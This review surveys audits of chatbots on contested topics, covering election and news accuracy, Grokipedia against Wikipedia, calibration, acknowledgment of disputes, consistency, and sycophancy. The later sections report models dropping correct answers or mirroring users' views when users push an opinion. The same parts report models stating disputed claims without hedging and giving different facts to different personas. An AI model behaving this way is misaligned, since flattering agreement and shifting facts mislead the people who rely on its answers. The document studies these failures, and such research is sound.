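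Accuracy was 79.3% for questions in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages. When asked about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors, one chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10–12%, and it answered 10%. The audit marked this as wrong because the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. The audit checked whether answers matched the article, not which estimate was better.

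English Wikipedia was the most-cited source in the audit. Chatbots and Wikipedia are therefore not fully independent, and an error in a Wikipedia article can reach chatbot users who never open the article.

Suzgun and Zou also added a small falsehood to some of the US and Canadian questions, such as a quotation credited to the wrong person. The four models they tested this way had scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

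People who feel strongly about a subject may well ask more questions that assume something false. If so, chatbots would make more errors on contested topics in real use, even if they answered neutral questions on those topics as accurately as on any others. The audit doesn't test this, because it doesn't separate contested stories from uncontested ones.

### Voting rules and false claims about elections

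Americans dispute some questions about elections, such as whether postal voting is secure, but many others have settled answers, such as the date of Election Day. An audit that reports one error rate for all election questions can't show which kind produced the errors.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, kept the two apart. They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, and tested six chatbots in June 2026. For each of ten US states they wrote 15 practical questions, on matters such as registration and identification, and five leading questions built on disputed or false claims, such as mass voting by noncitizens. Each chatbot answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers.

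Seven analysts compared the answers to the practical questions with official rules. To pass, an answer had to be current, correct and complete enough for a voter to act on. A language model labeled each reply to a leading question by whether it refuted the claim in the question, and people checked 5% of the labels.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Practical questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
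| Practical questions: outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| Disputed claims: refuted | 91% | 89% |
| Disputed claims: endorsed | 1% | 2% |

The chatbots appeared to do better on the contested questions, possibly because journalists and fact-checkers have spent years debunking stories of stolen elections. They did best on specific allegations of past fraud and worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six failed to refute the premise of a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's completed ballots, in North Carolina.

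Most errors on practical questions concerned rules that had changed or that depended on circumstances. Minnesota now lets any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but many answers gave the old rule that the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a postal ballot. All six chatbots got this wrong in at least one language.

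The Pennsylvania example shows how controversy could cause errors indirectly. The rule changed because people had fought over it, and the chatbots still gave the old one. This can happen even when nobody disputes what the court decided. de la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, so the error rates they found are probably higher than those for a random selection of states would be.

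Search seems to help with practical questions. When a chatbot cited no sources, probably because it hadn't searched, only a third of its answers were complete. But accuracy didn't rise with the number of citations. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had the highest scores in English, 89% and 84%, although GPT-5.5 gave the fewest citations and Gemini the most.

The percentages for practical questions and disputed claims aren't directly comparable. A practical answer failed if it left out an important deadline, while a reply to a false claim passed if it rejected the claim, even if it contained a wrong date or an invented source.

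Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, described his team's test of chatbots to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but one in three answers contained a factual error, and half had either an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

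Forum AI, a company co-founded by Campbell Brown, Meta's former head of news partnerships, reported much worse results. Its *Introducing NewsBench* covers 3,136 questions on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and everyday consumer matters. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave 12,542 answers in total. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. Grok's rate was nearly 52%, so the other three must have averaged about 31% if each chatbot answered the same number of election questions.

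Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90% of election answers failed. An answer could fail for a factual error, political bias or poor choice of sources, so the figure is not an error rate. The company describes the answers as "expert-judged", but its own AI model, which experts had helped to build, graded them.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg (republished in The Star) that the company would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing political views even-handedly. The comment about even-handedness addresses the charge of bias but not the factual errors. The other three companies did not comment.

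The gap between 36% and 12% does not show that chatbots improved between the two audits. Forum AI published its results in May and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested in June, and they used different questions and graders. The Star gives an error rate only for elections. A rate for the everyday consumer questions would have been more useful here, because the same grader would have assessed both contested and uncontested subjects.

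States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI became more accurate on voting questions before the 2026 midterms, though their answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent. In February 2026, during the study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries in reply to election questions in private browsing mode and began giving only links, CyberScoop reports. A result can go out of date when a company changes what it allows its product to answer.

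### Describing disputed subjects

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight free chatbots on 30 topics across 15 countries, including caste in India, secularism in France and the military dictatorship in Argentina. A good answer on these topics has to be accurate and describe the dispute fairly, whereas a grader can look up the answers to questions about voting deadlines and conspiracy theories. During 2025, the chatbots wrote short descriptions in English and local languages, and experts scored them from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, neutrality, balance and tone.

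The overall scores, which average all four ratings, varied little by kind of topic. Healthcare and other social policy topics averaged about 4.13, and historical memory and corruption about 3.98. This 0.15-point difference is smaller than the roughly half-point gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. There were only 30 topics, chosen for their sensitivity, so choosing a few different ones could have changed the order.

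The chatbots' main weakness on historical memory and corruption was balance. They usually gave the outline of Argentina's dictatorship correctly, but differed in how carefully they handled the disputed number of victims. Descriptions of West Papua, a region of Indonesia with an independence movement, often mentioned "long-standing tensions" but omitted the allegations of abuse by security forces. Counting errors would miss this kind of omission, because the answer might contain no false statements.

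How well chatbots handle a contested topic seems to depend more on how much has been published about it than on how bitter the dispute is. Several chatbots described the persecution of gay people in Egypt in detail, including police entrapment and forced medical examinations. Human-rights groups have documented these abuses for decades. Romania's health service is a less contentious subject, but the chatbots largely left out the hospital fires and corruption scandals that dominate Romanian coverage.

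Grok had the highest overall average in this study, 4.59, but the highest error rate in Forum AI's audit. The two audits tested different chatbot versions on different questions, so neither ranking is a good guide to which chatbot to trust on disputed subjects in general.

### New rumours

A false claim is harder to check before anyone has debunked it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this with chatbots in 2026. Reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before Full Fact published its own article on the claim, then asked again afterwards.

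Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by AI models in five months. It doesn't give the total number of answers, so an error rate can't be calculated, and some entries combine the same mistake by several models. The list is more useful for showing what went wrong. Of the entries, 32 concern pictures or footage. Grok said that an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances was real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences.

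Many of these rumours were political, but the models also had trouble telling where an image came from when its subject was uncontroversial. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models accepted as real a fake picture of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission.

Publishing a fact-check often improved the models' answers, as expected if those answers depend on what a search can find. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself afterwards, but two Gemini models continued to call the Artemis picture real. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then incorrectly said he wasn't the mayor.

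OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than the normal ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. These are reasonable objections to treating the errors as typical of what the public sees. Five of the six chatbots in the election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues also answered through developer interfaces, so the same caution applies to most of that study.

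Chatbots can sometimes reject propaganda without a local fact-check. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, quoted in the story, said a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

### Whether the audits have an uncontested comparison group

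To measure the effect of controversy, an audit would need to score answers to contested and uncontested questions by the same standard. The five largest sources of evidence above fall short of this in different ways.

| Audit | Uncontested material | Contested material | Obstacle to a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules and dates | False claims about elections | Different scoring for each |
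| Stanford HAI | Details from news stories | Not separated | No result by type of story |
| Forum AI | Everyday consumer questions | Elections, foreign affairs | Reported error rate is for elections |
| Dragomir and colleagues | None | All 30 topics | No comparison group |
| Full Fact | A few rumours, such as the Artemis picture | Mostly political rumours | No total number of answers |

The election audit would be much more informative if analysts also asked chatbots how to renew a driving licence in the same ten states and graded those answers as strictly as the ones on voting. Licence rules also vary by state and change over time, but they are less politically contentious. If chatbots made as many mistakes on them, controversy probably would not explain the errors on voting rules.

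### Grokipedia and Wikipedia on the same subjects

An AI-written encyclopedia can be compared with Wikipedia on the same subjects. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, which Musk presented as an alternative to Wikipedia because he considered Wikipedia politically biased. Grok, xAI's language model, chooses the sources and writes the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit, so opposing editors don't argue over the wording as they do on Wikipedia.

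*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared the sources cited in 1,000 of the English Wikipedia's most-revised articles with those cited in their Grokipedia counterparts. Grokipedia's articles were longer but had fewer citations per thousand words (21.8, against Wikipedia's 34.0). A language model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types, such as academic work, journalism and government publications. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The academic share was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia.

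For each pair, the team also calculated how much the mix of source types differed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when the two mixes are identical and about 0.83 when they share no source types.

| Subject | Pairs | Academic share, Wikipedia | Academic share, Grokipedia | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and society | 114 | 36% | 14% | 0.313 |
| Culture | 517 | 14% | under 5% | 0.276 |
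| Geography | 296 | 29% | 12% | 0.251 |
| Science and technology | 73 | 35% | 25% | 0.251 |

Sources diverged most on history and society, but an article's subject explained only about 2% of the variation in distance. This is only weak evidence that Grok departs further from Wikipedia on disputed subjects. The categories are also rough, since the program that sorted the articles put the Holocaust, the American Revolutionary War and George Washington under geography.

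For individual articles, too, controversy isn't clearly linked to how much the sources differ. The eight pairs with the most different sources include those on the Holocaust and Vladimir Lenin, but also those on Marilyn Monroe and *Warriors*, a series of novels. The pairs on Switzerland, tropical cyclones and the iPod have some of the most similar sources. All the articles are heavily revised, so the sample has no rarely edited pages for comparison.

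Sorting citations involves judgement. A second language model agreed with the first on 81.8% of a test sample, and where the models disagreed, two people agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Fine distinctions, such as between news and opinion, are therefore uncertain, but this probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 36% against 14%. More academic sources don't guarantee a more accurate article, and the study didn't check whether the sources supported the text.

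Mehdizadeh and colleagues also review earlier comparisons. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled the Wikipedia versions, while the rest were substantially rewritten. In the rewritten entries on religion, history, and literature and art, Grokipedia's news sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's. Eibl and colleagues found that the two texts differed more in later sections of an article, especially on controversial topics. This is the most direct evidence that controversy affects how much the encyclopedias differ, but it concerns wording and framing. Vlahos and colleagues used language models to judge biographies of politicians and found more ideological bias in Grokipedia.

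An earlier result from Triedman and Mantzarlis seems to contradict the finding on academic sources. Among the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cited most, they found more academic ones on Grokipedia's list. Differences in method may explain much of the discrepancy. In the newer study, by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, about 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. They classified the book itself, usually as academic, whereas a count of websites would record only the host. Grokipedia also changed between the studies.

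As Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe them, these comparisons cover wording, framing, sources and bias, and none counts factual errors. They therefore can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate on contested subjects. To count errors, experts could check statements on which paired articles disagree, such as different death tolls for the same massacre, without knowing which encyclopedia each statement came from. They would also need to check a sample of statements on which the articles agree, because Grok may have copied Wikipedia's mistakes.

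## Confidence, hedging and consistency on contested questions

A chatbot that gives the wrong number of civilian deaths does less harm if it also says it is unsure. Error counts don't measure whether the chatbot said so, or whether it would have given the same number to someone who worded the question differently.

### Calculating calibration error

The usual measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by how confident it was, find the gap in each group between its average confidence and the share of answers it got right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

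$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \times |a_b - c_b|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ᵇ is the number in group *b*, *a*ᵇ is the share of those answers that are correct, and *c*ᵇ is the model's average confidence in them.

Suppose a model answers 20 uncontested and 20 contested factual questions. In each set it is 90% confident in ten answers and 60% confident in the other ten.

| | Correct at 90% confidence | Correct at 60% confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
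|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 70% | 0.05 |
| Contested | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.15 |

The error is ½ × |0.9 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.05 for the uncontested questions and ½ × |0.7 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.15 for the contested ones. Both sets have the same accuracy (70%) and average confidence (75%). But on the contested questions, the model is right just as often when it is 60% sure as when it is 90% sure, so users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

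A real test needs far more than 20 answers. On sets this small, even a perfectly calibrated model would average an error of about 0.095 by luck, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.15 could easily be chance. A low error also doesn't show that a model's confidence helps anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones, because a model that gave 70% confidence for every answer would have zero error on both sets.

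Researchers can use this formula for politicised facts and for undisputed details within contested topics. They can't use it for value disputes, which have no correct answers to count, so *a*ᵇ can't be calculated. For those, a grader can still check whether the model's answer mentions the disagreement and represents the main sides. On open questions, a grader can also compare the model's confidence with the experts'.

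Calibration varies with the kind of question. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) had models express their confidence by choosing from a list of phrases. The best models of the time were well calibrated on science exam questions but less so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. These misconceptions resemble politicised facts more than exam questions do, but the result is still poor evidence about calibration on contested topics. Many of the misconceptions have nothing to do with politics. TruthfulQA was also designed to catch models repeating human mistakes, and almost any model will look overconfident on a set of trick questions.

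### Estimating how confident climate scientists are

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, labels many statements in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The scientists who write the reports choose each label based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The labels give researchers a standard for how sure a good answer should sound, which they usually lack on open questions.

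In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 statements about climate change, each labelled with scientists' confidence in it, and asked three models to guess the labels on 300 of them. The public argues about climate change as a whole, but scientists consider some of these statements nearly certain and others doubtful. The test therefore compares settled and open questions within one contested topic, which holds the politics roughly constant.

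GPT-4 correctly guessed 44.3% of the labels showing how confident climate experts were in each statement, or 47.0% after seeing four examples. Three college-educated people who weren't climate experts guessed about 36% correctly. All three models overestimated the experts' confidence in statements labelled low or medium confidence.

GPT-4's main problem was telling weak claims from strong ones, rather than overconfidence about open questions. With the four labels scored from 0 to 3, its guesses without examples were on average only 0.04 too high. But when the experts' confidence rose by one level, GPT-4's average guess rose by only 0.22 of a level. A model that gives nearly everything a middling label will sound too sure of the weak claims and not sure enough of the strong ones. This is still bad for users, because the model would present a doubtful projection and a well-established finding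 in much the same tone.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models.

| | Labels guessed correctly | Average overestimate, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | 0.03 |
| Small model trained on the other ClimateX statements | 53.7% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 0.07 |
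| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | 0.44 |
| Non-experts | 36.2% | not given |

Without search, the best score had barely improved in two years. Longer reasoning didn't help either, and beyond a modest amount it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less accurate and more overconfident.

Search made a huge difference, probably because it let models copy the panel's labels. The panel's reports are online, and each label appears in brackets at the end of its sentence. The models in DeVerna and colleagues' study could copy PolitiFact's verdicts in much the same way. The score of 89.3% shows that models with search can find a published expert judgment, but not that they can weigh the evidence for a claim that no panel has rated.

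Even the answers given from memory may rely on confidence levels recalled from the training data. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 distinguished confidence levels about twice as well in a report published before its training data ended as in two later ones. The difference in subject could also explain this, because the earlier report covers physical science and the later ones cover the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

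These tests measure how accurately a model identifies experts' level of certainty, rather than whether its confidence in its own answers is justified. A model could therefore do badly on them and still have a low calibration error.

### Whether models acknowledge a dispute

When a question has no agreed answer, a good reply should at least say so. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DEBATEQA* with 2,941 debatable questions, some from Sun and colleagues' Quora collection. For each question, they found several documents on websites they considered trustworthy, had GPT-4 extract the different points of view, and asked three people to check the results.

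The researchers scored 12 models on 1,000 of the questions, using two measures. For "dispute awareness", a language model classifies whether each reply acknowledges that the question is debatable. For "perspective diversity", a small language model estimates how likely the text of each collected viewpoint would be as a restatement of the reply. The text is more likely if the reply already covered that viewpoint. The score adds up how unlikely the text is for each viewpoint, so a lower score is better.

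| Model | Acknowledged the dispute | Perspective diversity (lower is better) | Average length in tokens (word pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 3.07 | 434 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5% | 3.09 | 432 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.7% | 4.09 | 252 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4% | 5.28 | 141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% | 4.63 | 199 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 79.2% | 6.56 | 72 |
| Phi-3 mini | 71.6% | 4.82 | 218 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Even the tiny Qwen2 0.5B usually mentioned the dispute. Differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, because the judge's ratings matched people's only about 80% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.6% with this judge and 92.0% with a different one.

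The diversity score largely follows reply length. Of the 12 models, the five that wrote the longest replies also had the five highest scores. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the measure, since a longer reply has room for more viewpoints and the measure's rankings agreed well with people's. But Claude's lower ranking may reflect a tendency to answer briefly more than a failure to recognize other viewpoints.

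Prompting can also make models acknowledge disputes more often. The figures above come from prompts that gave no hint of a debate. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues told five models that the questions were debatable and asked for detailed answers. Claude's rate of acknowledging disputes rose from 86.5% to 98%, and Phi-3 mini's from 76.5% to 96%. However, the models didn't have to recognise for themselves that the questions were debatable, because the prompt told them.

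The test's biggest weakness is that it contains no settled questions for comparison. Suppose one model reports a dispute in 95% of its replies to debatable questions and 5% of its replies to settled ones, while a second model does so in 98% and 60%. The second would rank higher on dispute awareness, even though it treats most settled questions as open. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that developers could use the measure to build models that do this.

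Not all of the existing questions are ones on which experts disagree. One is about how crop circles form, and the paper illustrates its method with the viewpoint that extraterrestrials left them. A model that plainly answered that people make crop circles might lose a point for not mentioning a debate. When a fact is politicised, it is accurate to acknowledge that some people disagree, but the reply should also make clear that the experts don't.

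### Contested claims stated without hedging

A model that usually acknowledges disputes can still routinely sound certain on particular kinds of question. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, looked for such cases in GPT-4o mini, which had acknowledged the dispute in 93.7% of its DebateQA replies. The team works at Google DeepMind and was mainly testing a method for finding patterns in model behavior.

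1. An AI agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposes a pattern, for example that GPT-4o mini states disputed claims about nutrition as plain fact.
2. It writes 20 ordinary questions that fit the pattern, such as "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" The questions must not ask for certainty.
3. GPT-4o mini answers, and a program counts the answers that contain no hedging words at all.
4. A statistical test checks whether the share of such answers is above 33%. If the evidence is promising but weak, the agent can test the pattern again with new questions.
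5. After 600 questions, the method keeps only the patterns with strong evidence. It sets the bar so that, on average, no more than about 10% of the patterns it keeps should be false.
6. To check the method, a fresh agent tests each surviving pattern on about 100 new questions.

The new method, DISCO, found about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all held up in the final check. Therefore, in some areas, GPT-4o mini often states disputed claims without qualification, despite its high average on DebateQA.

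Simpler ways of looking for these patterns failed. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits, the agent derived an average of 7.5 patterns per run from the model's replies, but on average fewer than one held up. Spreading the 600 questions evenly over a fixed list of subject categories produced about two patterns per run, and none held up. The second result suggests that unhedged answers are concentrated in narrow kinds of question rather than whole subjects, though spreading questions thinly also makes any pattern harder to detect.

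The twelve patterns don't show how common such cases are, because the agent searched specifically for bad ones. The 33% threshold is also a judgement, based on Madras and colleagues' assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge in at least two-thirds of its answers on contested topics. The agent, rather than a panel of experts, classifies claims as contested. If it misclassifies a settled claim, a confident answer may be right.

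Counting words is a crude way to detect hedging too. "Some historians blame drought and others blame invaders" reports a dispute about the end of the Bronze Age, but might not contain any word on the list. A single "perhaps" would make an otherwise dogmatic answer count as hedged.

### Consistency on controversial and uncontroversial topics

Moore and colleagues made the most direct comparison of consistency on contested and uncontested topics. GPT-4 labeled the topics, and people checked the labels. The collection has 8,005 questions on 335 topics if translations are counted separately. Without translations, it has 180 topics, 99 of them controversial, with about four questions per topic and roughly five wordings of each question. The researchers deleted topics, such as education reform, whose questions were too vague or too loosely related.

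The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-4o and several others. For most tests, a model chose between answers that supported or opposed the topic, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They then calculated an inconsistency score for each set of answers:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{JS}(C, P_i)$$

Each *P*ⁱ is the model's split between support and opposition on one question, and *C* is the split that lies closest to all of them on average. JS is the Jensen–Shannon measure that Mehdizadeh and colleagues used to compare the sources of Grokipedia and Wikipedia. The score is zero if the model always gives the same split. It reaches its maximum of about 0.46 if the model is completely certain every time but supports the topic in half its answers and opposes it in the other half. (That maximum matches the square-root form of JS, which the example further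 down also uses.)

Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones across languages and countries. Across related questions on the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, at about 17%.

In a set of American topics, Llama 3 scored zero on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. People's scores varied similarly, while the base version of Llama 3 was more consistent on average and varied less between topics.

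| | Average score | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, tuned as an assistant | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Other base models were also more consistent than their tuned versions, except for Llama 3 when the researchers compared only paraphrases of the same question. These differences could mean that tuning makes models less consistent on contested topics, but some properties of the score complicate that interpretation.

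A tendency to answer yes may explain part of the gap in consistency between controversial and uncontroversial topics. A yes meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always answered yes would seem to change sides on 6% of the uncontroversial questions and 35% of the controversial ones. Such a tendency is plausible, because Lachenmaier and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much more accurate when the correct answer was yes. It can't explain the whole gap, because models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics across paraphrases, where a yes means the same thing each time.

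Taking different sides on related questions can also be reasonable. Someone might consider euthanasia morally acceptable but oppose legalising it for fear that relatives would pressure the sick. Questions about Thanksgiving or national parks seldom create such tensions. Consistency across paraphrases is a better test of reliability, because the answer to "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" should not change with the wording.

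### How an undecided model can look consistent

A model can get a low inconsistency score without having a stable view. If it splits its probability almost evenly on every question, it will score as consistent because its answers all lie close together near the middle.

Suppose four models each answer two questions about euthanasia.

| Model | Probability of support, question 1 | Probability of support, question 2 | Preferred side changes? | Inconsistency score |
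|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 95% | no | 0 |
| Changeable | 95% | 5% | yes | 0.38 |
| Leaning | 70% | 30% | yes | 0.14 |
| Undecided | 55% | 45% | yes | 0.04 |

The changeable, leaning and undecided models all switch from support to opposition. But the undecided model's score is only about a tenth of the changeable model's, and is close to the score of the steady model, whose answers stay firmly on one side.

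Moore and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They rejected entropy, a simpler measure, partly because it depends only on which answer the model prefers and so treats a hesitant change of answer the same as a confident one. Their choice is sensible for measuring how much a model's answers change, but it means that a comparison between base and tuned models also depends on how confident each kind of model is in its answers.

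The base version of Llama 3 fits the pattern of an undecided model fairly well. Its scores never came near the maximum, as they would if it switched between confident answers, and never reached zero, as the tuned version's did on women's rights. The scores alone can't distinguish weak preferences from firm ones that occasionally reverse, since both would produce scores like these.

This could easily be checked by counting how often each model's preferred side changes and reporting how much probability it gives to that side. If the base model changed sides less often than the tuned one, it would be more consistent. If it changed sides just as often but with probabilities near 50%, it would appear consistent mostly because it barely favored either side.

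The same problem affects the comparison with people. Human participants had to choose one answer, which counts as complete certainty, so any change of mind received the full penalty. Models received a smaller penalty when they were less certain. The finding that large models are at least as consistent as people may therefore overstate the models' relative consistency.

The format of the question also affects consistency. Most of the models compared in the study became somewhat less consistent when asked for arguments instead of a choice between options. Asking for arguments is closer to how people use chatbots, so the multiple-choice scores probably overstate how consistent the models would be in conversation.

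All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o, the strongest overall, had the smallest gap between controversial and uncontroversial topics. Newer models may have smaller gaps still, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Different facts for different people

In November 2025, *ConsistencyAI* tested whether newer models select the same facts for different people. The researchers asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 politically relevant topics. They repeated every request 100 times, each time adding a description of a different invented American, with details such as age, sex, education and occupation. The descriptions came from a collection designed to match the makeup of the US population.

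A program converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 would mean that every persona received facts with essentially the same meaning. The models' scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 and averaged 0.86, with xAI's Grok-4 scoring highest. Both the model's developer and the topic affected the scores.

A model might choose different facts each time even for the same person, so the researchers also ran a control in which they gave the model one persona 100 times. If a model scored 0.85 with 100 personas and 0.95 with one, the persona would probably account for much of the difference. If it scored 0.85 in both tests, the variation would be random. The researchers conclude that the persona can change the factual content as well as the style.

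Variation in this test can be appropriate. There are hundreds of true facts about housing costs, and a retired farmer may need different ones from a student in New York. But one person could also receive five facts that support one side of a value dispute while another receives five that support the other, which would be a serious failure.

A program that compares the overall meaning of answers may also miss small but important contradictions. "Crime by immigrants rose last year" and "Crime by immigrants fell last year" differ by only one word, so the program could rate them as very similar. For contested factual questions, it would be better to extract each claim from the answers given to different people and check whether the claims contradict each other.

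## Agreeing with the user on contested and settled questions

People who ask a chatbot about a disputed subject often include their opinion in the same message, which gives a sycophantic model something to agree with. On factual questions, researchers can count how often agreeing with the user makes the answer wrong, but value disputes need a different test.

### The sycophancy rate

To measure sycophancy on facts, researchers ask a question on its own, then ask it again with a wrong opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is X." Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, divide the correct answers that the model abandons by all the answers that were correct at first:

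$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{CI}{CC + CI}$$

*CI* is the number of questions that the model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after seeing the wrong opinion. *CC* is the number it answers correctly both times.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on its own, but gets 16 of those 80 wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer. Its sycophancy rate is 16/80, or 20%. A weaker model that starts with 40 right answers and also loses 16 has a rate of 40%.

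Some first answers may be lucky guesses, which almost any change to the prompt could alter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) screens out many of these by keeping only multiple-choice questions that the model still answers correctly after the options are reordered. It counts a question as flipped if at least one wrong opinion changes the answer, which is a strict standard because each extra opinion gives the model another chance to fail. All three models in the study had a higher flip rate when the user pressed the opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

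### Why value disputes need a test from both sides

The formula requires correct answers, which value disputes don't have. A researcher can instead have a supporter and an opponent of euthanasia ask the same model about it and see whether its verdict changes to match the user's view.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that testing only one side of a topic can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. Buchan gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, both sides of 25 topics, 20 times each. It agreed 90% of the time with a user who said that books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often with a user who said the opposite, so it had a stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, however, it agreed with the user whichever animal they preferred.

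The model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time on seven topics. Six were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, and the seventh was a common belief about sugar. On the six best-established facts, it agreed with the false statement less than 6% of the time. Part of the public disputes some of these facts, including that vaccines don't cause autism and that the moon landing was real.

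The prompt probably encouraged agreement, because it told the model to talk like a friend and avoid a balanced analysis. Hardly anyone argues seriously over tea and coffee, so the study mostly compares settled questions with unsettled ones, rather than with contested ones. One other topic, the ethics of zoos, is closer to a value dispute, and the model agreed with one side 73% of the time and with the other 87%.

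### Asking for an opinion and arguing for one

Nogueira and colleagues ran their test with three simulated users on 13 newer models and all 38 of their Brazilian topics. Claude Opus 4.6 played a supporter of the claim, an opponent and an undecided user in separate five-turn conversations. Qwen3.5 judged whether the tested model's final reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage. A model counted as sycophantic on a topic if its final reply agreed with the claim when the user supported it and disagreed when the user opposed it.

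The team ran every conversation in two ways. In one, the user kept asking for the model's opinion, more insistently each time. In the other, the user argued one side with facts and examples and never asked for an opinion. These are the results for nine of the models, with the median for all 13.

| Model | Topics on which it mirrored the user, when asked | When the user argued |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
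| Qwen3.5 | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| Sabiá-4 | 60.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

Median sycophancy was about 1.6 times as high when the user argued as when the user asked, less than the two to three times reported in the paper's summary. Llama 4 Maverick falls within the reported range and Gemini exceeds it, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 are at about 1.4. Kimi K2 mirrored the user slightly less under argument, so arguing doesn't make every current model more sycophantic.

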